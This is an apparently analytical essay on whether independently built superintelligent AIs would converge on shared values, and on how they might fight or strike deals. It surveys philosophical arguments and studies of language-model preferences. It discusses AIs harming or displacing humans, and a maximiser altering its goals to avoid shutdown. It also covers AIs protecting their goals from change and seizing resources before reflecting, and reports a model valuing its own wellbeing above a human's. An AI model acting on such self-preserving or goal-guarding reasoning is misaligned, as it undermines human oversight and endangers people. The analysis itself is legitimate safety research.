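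Rivalry between AIs isn't reliable protection for humans either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* notes that humans might try to play AIs off against each other, but that one of two hostile AIs might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other. AIs with different values might also make peace at humans' expense, like the paperclip and staple AIs. Humans would struggle to join such a deal because they couldn't check the AIs' code or offer comparable guarantees about their own behaviour.

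Suppose A and B agree that the solar system should contain as many blissful artificial minds as possible, and that humans take up too much room. A and B then satisfy the agreement premise and have nothing to fight over, but humans lose their planet. The AIs might not even see this as a war. Hanson asks whether a human who steps on an ant without trying very hard is waging total war, and suggests that an ant that understood what was happening might think so.

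In another post from the debate, Yudkowsky observes that someone with unlimited power could no longer excuse oppression as necessary to prevent a rebellion. Two AIs that trusted each other and had no other serious rivals would be in much the same position. They would not need to harm humans in self-defence, so what happened to humans would depend on whether the AIs' shared values gave any weight to people who disagreed with them.

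## Whether separately built superintelligences would converge

The original dilemma does not specify how likely two superintelligences are to disagree. If minds with different origins reliably came to hold the same final values, *d* would be close to zero, and it would hardly matter whether disagreement leads to war. Philosophers and AI researchers have described several ways such minds could come to agree, but some of these kinds of agreement would not rule out conflict.

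### Reasoning about final goals

Minds that reason well might all discover the same moral truths, just as separate civilisations would presumably discover that there are infinitely many primes. To share aims, they would also have to act on those truths. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) gives a reason to expect both. He argues that a superintelligence would have to reason about its own final goals, and that doing this well would tend to make it ethical.

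Petersen's argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was. Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and Petersen proposes coherence, which means the AI adjusts its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together. One objection is that any standard an AI used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen replies that coherence is too formal to be a goal in its own right.

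He then extends this to other minds. A program that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a descendant that inherits its goals. If it aims its descendants at its own goals, Petersen argues, it must recognize that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. It would therefore consider why they wanted paperclips, and would make useful ones. The designers' goals aren't sharply separated from other people's either, so the AI would end up looking for the goals that best reconcile everyone's. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

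Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from blurred boundaries to equal concern. Noon differs from midnight even though no sharp line separates day from night. Similarly, an AI could coherently care most about its own makers, less about their neighbours and hardly at all about people on another planet. Two such AIs with different makers would have different aims. Petersen also accepts that his argument doesn't cover an AI whose goal is simple enough to program exactly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described object.

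He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That estimate is for a general claim about all superintelligences, so squaring it to get 9% for two AIs would be a mistake. Even if the claim is true, two superintelligences would share an aim only if there is a single best way to reconcile everyone's goals.

### Competition between AIs

Competition could make AIs' goals more alike even if there is no moral truth for them to discover. An AI normally protects its final goals from change, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) that it may gain by changing them if others can see the change. For example, if a paperclip maximiser's makers were about to switch it off, it might rewrite itself to care about them too, because it would then survive and make more paperclips.

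AIs' utility functions could change greatly in a "hyper-competitive environment", where many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, all of them have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. If the AIs need allies and can see how much weight each potential ally gives to loyalty, an AI that gives it 51% of its utility function will attract better allies than one that gives it 50%, which must then raise its own share or die. The share keeps rising until the survivors have nearly the same utility function, with a little weight left for their original goals, such as making paperclips.

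Miller and colleagues stress that separately built superintelligences might not converge, partly because there may be no single best utility function. Suppose AIs meet in pairs to dispute 10 units of resources. Two passive AIs take 5 each, an aggressive AI takes all 10 from a passive one, and two aggressive AIs fight and lose 5 each. If half the population is aggressive, the aggressive AIs average ½ × (−5) + ½ × 10 = 2.5, and the passive ones average ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5. Neither type has an advantage, so both persist.

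The common utility function might also fail to prevent conflict. If every survivor wants its own survival above all, they have the same agent-relative aim but are still rivals. If they instead came to want the same outcome, they would start to cooperate, which would weaken the competition that had made them alike.

Two singletons would face little of this pressure, because each is supreme in its own domain and in little danger of being destroyed. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI that quickly becomes the most powerful agent will keep its original goals, and that one with a few powerful neighbours will make only some changes to them.

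### Norms that strangers would expect of each other

Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) applies the same idea to morality. He imagines asking members of every kind of civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. We can easily explain how a norm against stealing helps a civilisation to grow, since its members can make plans and don't have to guard everything they own, but a civilisation that flourishes because it endorses stealing is hard to describe. Everyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so they answer "bad".

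Critch thinks similar reasoning supports honesty and mutually beneficial trade, and implies that it is wrong for one civilisation to destroy another. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser that had never met could each work out that invasion breaks a rule the other would recognise.

Critch emphasises that recognising a norm is different from following it. He suggests that a norm could be the expected answer even if 99% of the population ignored it, as long as its usefulness was easier to see than that of the opposite norm. He gives self-interested reasons to comply, such as attracting partners and avoiding permanent enemies, but these are weakest for a power that expects to win quickly and has nobody else to impress.

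The norms are also vague where two AIs that feared each other would need precision. They only count against an act, other things being equal, and Critch doesn't expect easy agreement about exceptions such as self-defence, which an AI might use to justify a first strike. He defines stealing as a violation of boundaries that upsets settled expectations about who controls what. This protects each AI's home planet but doesn't determine who may take a star system that nobody has claimed. At most, such norms would give two AIs some shared rules of conduct, and their final values could remain as different as before.

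### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is right, intelligence alone would not bring minds to the same values. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if some moral beliefs did motivate by themselves, a highly intelligent AI might never form them, or might have stronger desires that override them. And even if some moral facts would move any fully rational agent, an AI might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

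Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this may be irrational but says that the man could still be highly intelligent. Petersen replies with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which Hortense saves money by booking a painful operation without full anaesthetic for a Tuesday. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes, so she must hire thugs to drag her future self to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense's goals defeat one another, so some final goals are bad even by the standards of planning. This rules out goals that keep changing, but not a steady desire for paperclips.

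The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. It implies only that intelligence alone wouldn't make two AIs agree. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence's goals could be predictable from its designers' intentions, or from a human brain if engineers used one as a template. Two AIs might therefore agree because similar people built them for similar purposes.

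### Why reflection might drive values apart

People with different moralities often agree about everyday cases. *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on how much anyone can trust minds unlike their own, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules all approve of charity and condemn robbing the poor. If each group followed its principles to the extreme, utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers might spend eternity singing hymns in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones.

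Carlsmith uses such cases to challenge a common argument about AI. Yudkowsky holds that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so an AI that resolved its conflicting motives could end up with any of a huge number of consistent goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't also apply to humans, whose motives are also messy and conflicting. He regards the claim that people would converge after reflection as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't claim that human values are bound to diverge, however, and he thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If convergence is doubtful for humans, who have similar brains and upbringings, it is more doubtful for minds with less in common.

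Forethought describes the same problem in terms of free parameters, questions that a moral theory leaves open. Suppose two AIs both become classical utilitarians. They must still decide what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which of countless possible experiences is best. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians splitting over "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", two slightly different recipes for turning matter into perfect pleasure. The method an AI uses to reflect on its values also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity, and how far to move from its original values. If there is no moral truth, two AIs seem unlikely to settle all these questions the same way.

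Forethought compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Suppose two AIs start at the same point and each repeatedly takes one step in a random direction. They are typically about 14 steps apart after 100 steps, and about 141 apart after 10,000. If each AI also moves a tenth of the way towards some fixed point before each step, the typical distance between them never rises much above 3 steps, and two AIs that started far apart would come together. The dispute about convergence is largely over whether anything draws reflection towards such a point. Forethought suggests that the arguments for the correct view might be stronger, or that having a good experience might incline a mind to believe that the experience is good, though this would help only if the AIs had experiences.

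Human history is weak evidence that values tend to converge. Many societies have moved towards liberal and democratic values, but this could be one contingent wave of change, or a result of economic conditions that advanced AI would end. It could also be due to pressure from powerful neighbours. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A singleton that had never had a neighbour wouldn't have faced such pressure.

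### Moral belief without motivation

Even if there are moral truths and both AIs find them, the AIs may not act on them. Philosophers disagree about how moral belief and motivation are connected. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes that stealing is wrong is thereby at least somewhat averse to it, while externalists hold that a person can believe this and be completely unmoved. If externalists are right, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could agree on every moral question and still want the same tonne of metal for different purposes.

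Internalism is more favourable to convergence, but Forethought points out that if moral beliefs change what people want, people who like their current desires have a reason not to acquire those beliefs. This reason might be especially strong for an AI that protects its final goals. A paperclip maximiser would avoid studying moral philosophy if it expected this to make it give away a third of its metal, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

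The kind of moral motive an AI starts with also matters. Someone who wants to do whatever is best will change course on learning that something else is better, but someone who wants to help the poor, and happens to believe this is best, may not. Forethought thinks most people are more like the second person. A company that trained its AI to care about a fixed list of things would also be giving it the second kind of motive.

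Suppose each of two AIs has an 80% chance of finding the moral truth and, if it does, a 50% chance of being moved by it. If all these chances are independent, each AI has a 40% chance of acting on the truth, and the chance that both do is 16%. If the 50% instead reflects uncertainty about whether moral belief motivates every mind or none, the chance that both act on the truth is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%. In either case, the AIs are more likely than not to have different aims, unless they have some other reason to want the same things.

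If there is no moral truth, and morality is whatever a mind would want after reflection, a mind's moral beliefs would closely match its motives. But there would be less reason to expect two minds to have the same morality.

### What language models prefer

Present AI systems offer a limited test of whether capable minds come to want the same things. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They estimated how much utility each model assigned to each outcome from its choices. The more capable models had more consistent preferences, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

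They then compared the models' utilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of utilities are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had utilities substantially more similar to each other, including models from different families.

A high similarity score between two AIs' values can hide the differences most likely to matter. Suppose one AI gives three outcomes utilities of 10, 9 and −10, and another gives them 9, 10 and −10. The cosine similarity between these sets of utilities is above 0.99, because no utility differs by more than 1, but the AIs disagree about which outcome is best. If they were powerful enough to avoid everything they both hated, they would still have that disagreement.

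Two models with agent-relative aims can also give identical scores but pursue different outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If two models both rate "my own wellbeing" highly, their scores match, but each may favor itself over the other. Similarly, both may rate "you receive a pet parrot" highly, but if there is only one parrot, only one of them can receive it.

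Critics question whether such scores measure stable values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models over 1.2 million choices, either as bare questions or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The models' broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. After a change of that size, a model that had valued one life in one region as much as 10 in another might value it as much as about 4 or 25. In a related test where the models ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least. Agreement between two AIs in a laboratory might therefore not hold in a crisis.

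Another problem is that models may not act on the preferences they state, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) addressed this by making each of 20 models from 10 providers start work on the task it chose. The researchers measured agreement between models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models put the options in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

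- **Types of question.** The median correlation between pairs of models was about 0.79. Nearly all the models liked explaining concepts and disliked making ethical judgements.
- **Professional tasks.** When the models chose between jobs from nine industries, correlations were typically between 0.5 and 0.6, and several pairs of models showed almost no agreement or slightly opposed preferences. Strong models tended to resemble other strong models, and weak models other weak ones.

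These preferences are about work rather than ethics. But Wang and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Huang and others, who found that stated values were almost perfectly consistent across models, much more so than across people, but that the models' behaviour often departed from those values. Present models may therefore agree more in the values they state than in how they act.

### Shared training and independent minds

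Similarity between these models would be stronger evidence for convergence if they had developed independently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models are similar mainly because they are trained on much of the same human writing. Companies also use similar methods after this training to make their models helpful and inoffensive. Greater capability could strengthen these influences without bringing a model closer to moral truth, because a larger model may absorb the shared material more thoroughly.

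Models might have similar values because reasoning leads all minds to the same values, or only because the models learned from the same texts. If similarity is equally likely under both explanations, finding it shouldn't change anyone's view about which is correct. A better experiment would train AIs on unrelated bodies of experience, perhaps in simulated worlds with different histories, and check whether their values became more alike as they grew more capable.

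Some of the similarities are still puzzling. For example, Wang and colleagues note that models' dislike of real-estate work has no obvious source in training. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, raises the possibility that nearly all failures to give AIs the intended values would, for reasons nobody yet understands, produce AIs with the same unintended values. Those AIs could share an aim without any of them having discovered a moral truth.

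Shared training would also influence superintelligences built by rival companies on Earth, which is a reason to expect some agreement between them. This reason doesn't apply to an AI from another civilisation. Companies on Earth can also train their models to have different values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. A government could use the same technique to give its AI national loyalties.

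### When near agreement is enough

Even if exact convergence is unlikely, the AIs' values might still end up close. Whether that would be enough to prevent conflict depends on how much each AI values what the other would do with the same resources. Suppose A and B dispute 100 galaxies, and each values every extra galaxy as much as the last. A galaxy is worth 1 to an AI if used in that AI's favourite way and *s* if used in the other's. As in the earlier bargaining example, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units of value from the fighting.

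| *s* | Each AI's value from an equal split | A's expected value from war | A's value from giving B everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 86 | 90 |

When *s* is above five sixths, for example 0.9, A would rather surrender every galaxy than fight, and so would B, which has a smaller chance of winning. Near agreement in this sense would prevent conflict almost as well as having the same aim.

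But moral theories can sound almost identical and still give a very low *s*. If A wants hedonium-1 and regards hedonium-2 as worthless, *s* is 0, although both AIs are utilitarians who want to fill the universe with pleasure. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods, so if Annie and Bob divide 100 galaxies equally, each gets a value of 50. If each also considers the other's worship sinful and values a galaxy of it at −0.2, each gets 50 − 10 = 40.

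Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, has less in common with Annie but can compromise with her more easily. If they fill every galaxy with temples surrounded by wilderness, each might consider the result 95% as good as her ideal. The difference between two moral views is therefore a poor guide to how much conflict to expect between their holders.

Small differences in values can matter more as AIs become richer. Suppose two AIs agree that every human should live well, which takes one galaxy, and disagree only about how to use the rest. If they have two galaxies, they agree about half of their resources. If they have 100, they agree about 1%. Forethought expects very rich agents to spend most of their resources on the desires that are hardest to satisfy, and these may be the ones on which they differ most. Near agreement is more likely to be enough to prevent conflict if both AIs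 can satisfy all their desires with far less than the available resources.

### Convergence that comes too late

Two AIs that would agree after long reflection can still fight before they reach agreement. With a 0.1% chance of war in each year they disagree, the total risk is about 1% if they take ten years to converge, 10% if they take a century and 63% if they take a thousand years.

Speed might solve much of this problem. Forethought imagines AIs running billions of processes of reflection at once, each simulating millions of years of thought, so a change of values that would take humans many generations might take a superintelligence an afternoon. But an AI that expects reflection to replace its present goals has a reason to secure resources for those goals before reflecting. And if only one of the two AIs postpones its decisions while it reflects, the other may claim the available territory.

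The proposed routes to convergence would take effect at different times. In Petersen's account, an AI develops its ethics while it is still working out what its goals are, which could be early enough to prevent conflict. In Miller and colleagues' account, the AIs become alike because those with less competitive goals don't survive, so much of the conflict comes before the convergence. Critch's norms could help from the first meeting, since each AI can work them out alone.

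Expecting to agree eventually could keep two AIs from fighting an early war, but only if both care about what they would want after reflection. Neither would then have much to gain by seizing the other's territory, because both would expect to use it in the same way eventually. An AI that cares only about its present goals would see future agreement as a threat, because it would expect its successor to abandon those goals.

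AIs that don't know what they will value after reflection might do best to make a deal before they find out. Forethought points out that people who don't yet know their considered values may accept a fair procedure that they would reject later. Two AIs could agree to leave most of space untouched until both had finished reflecting, and then divide whatever they still disagreed about. This would work only if both could bind themselves to the agreement, as with the deals over future power described earlier.
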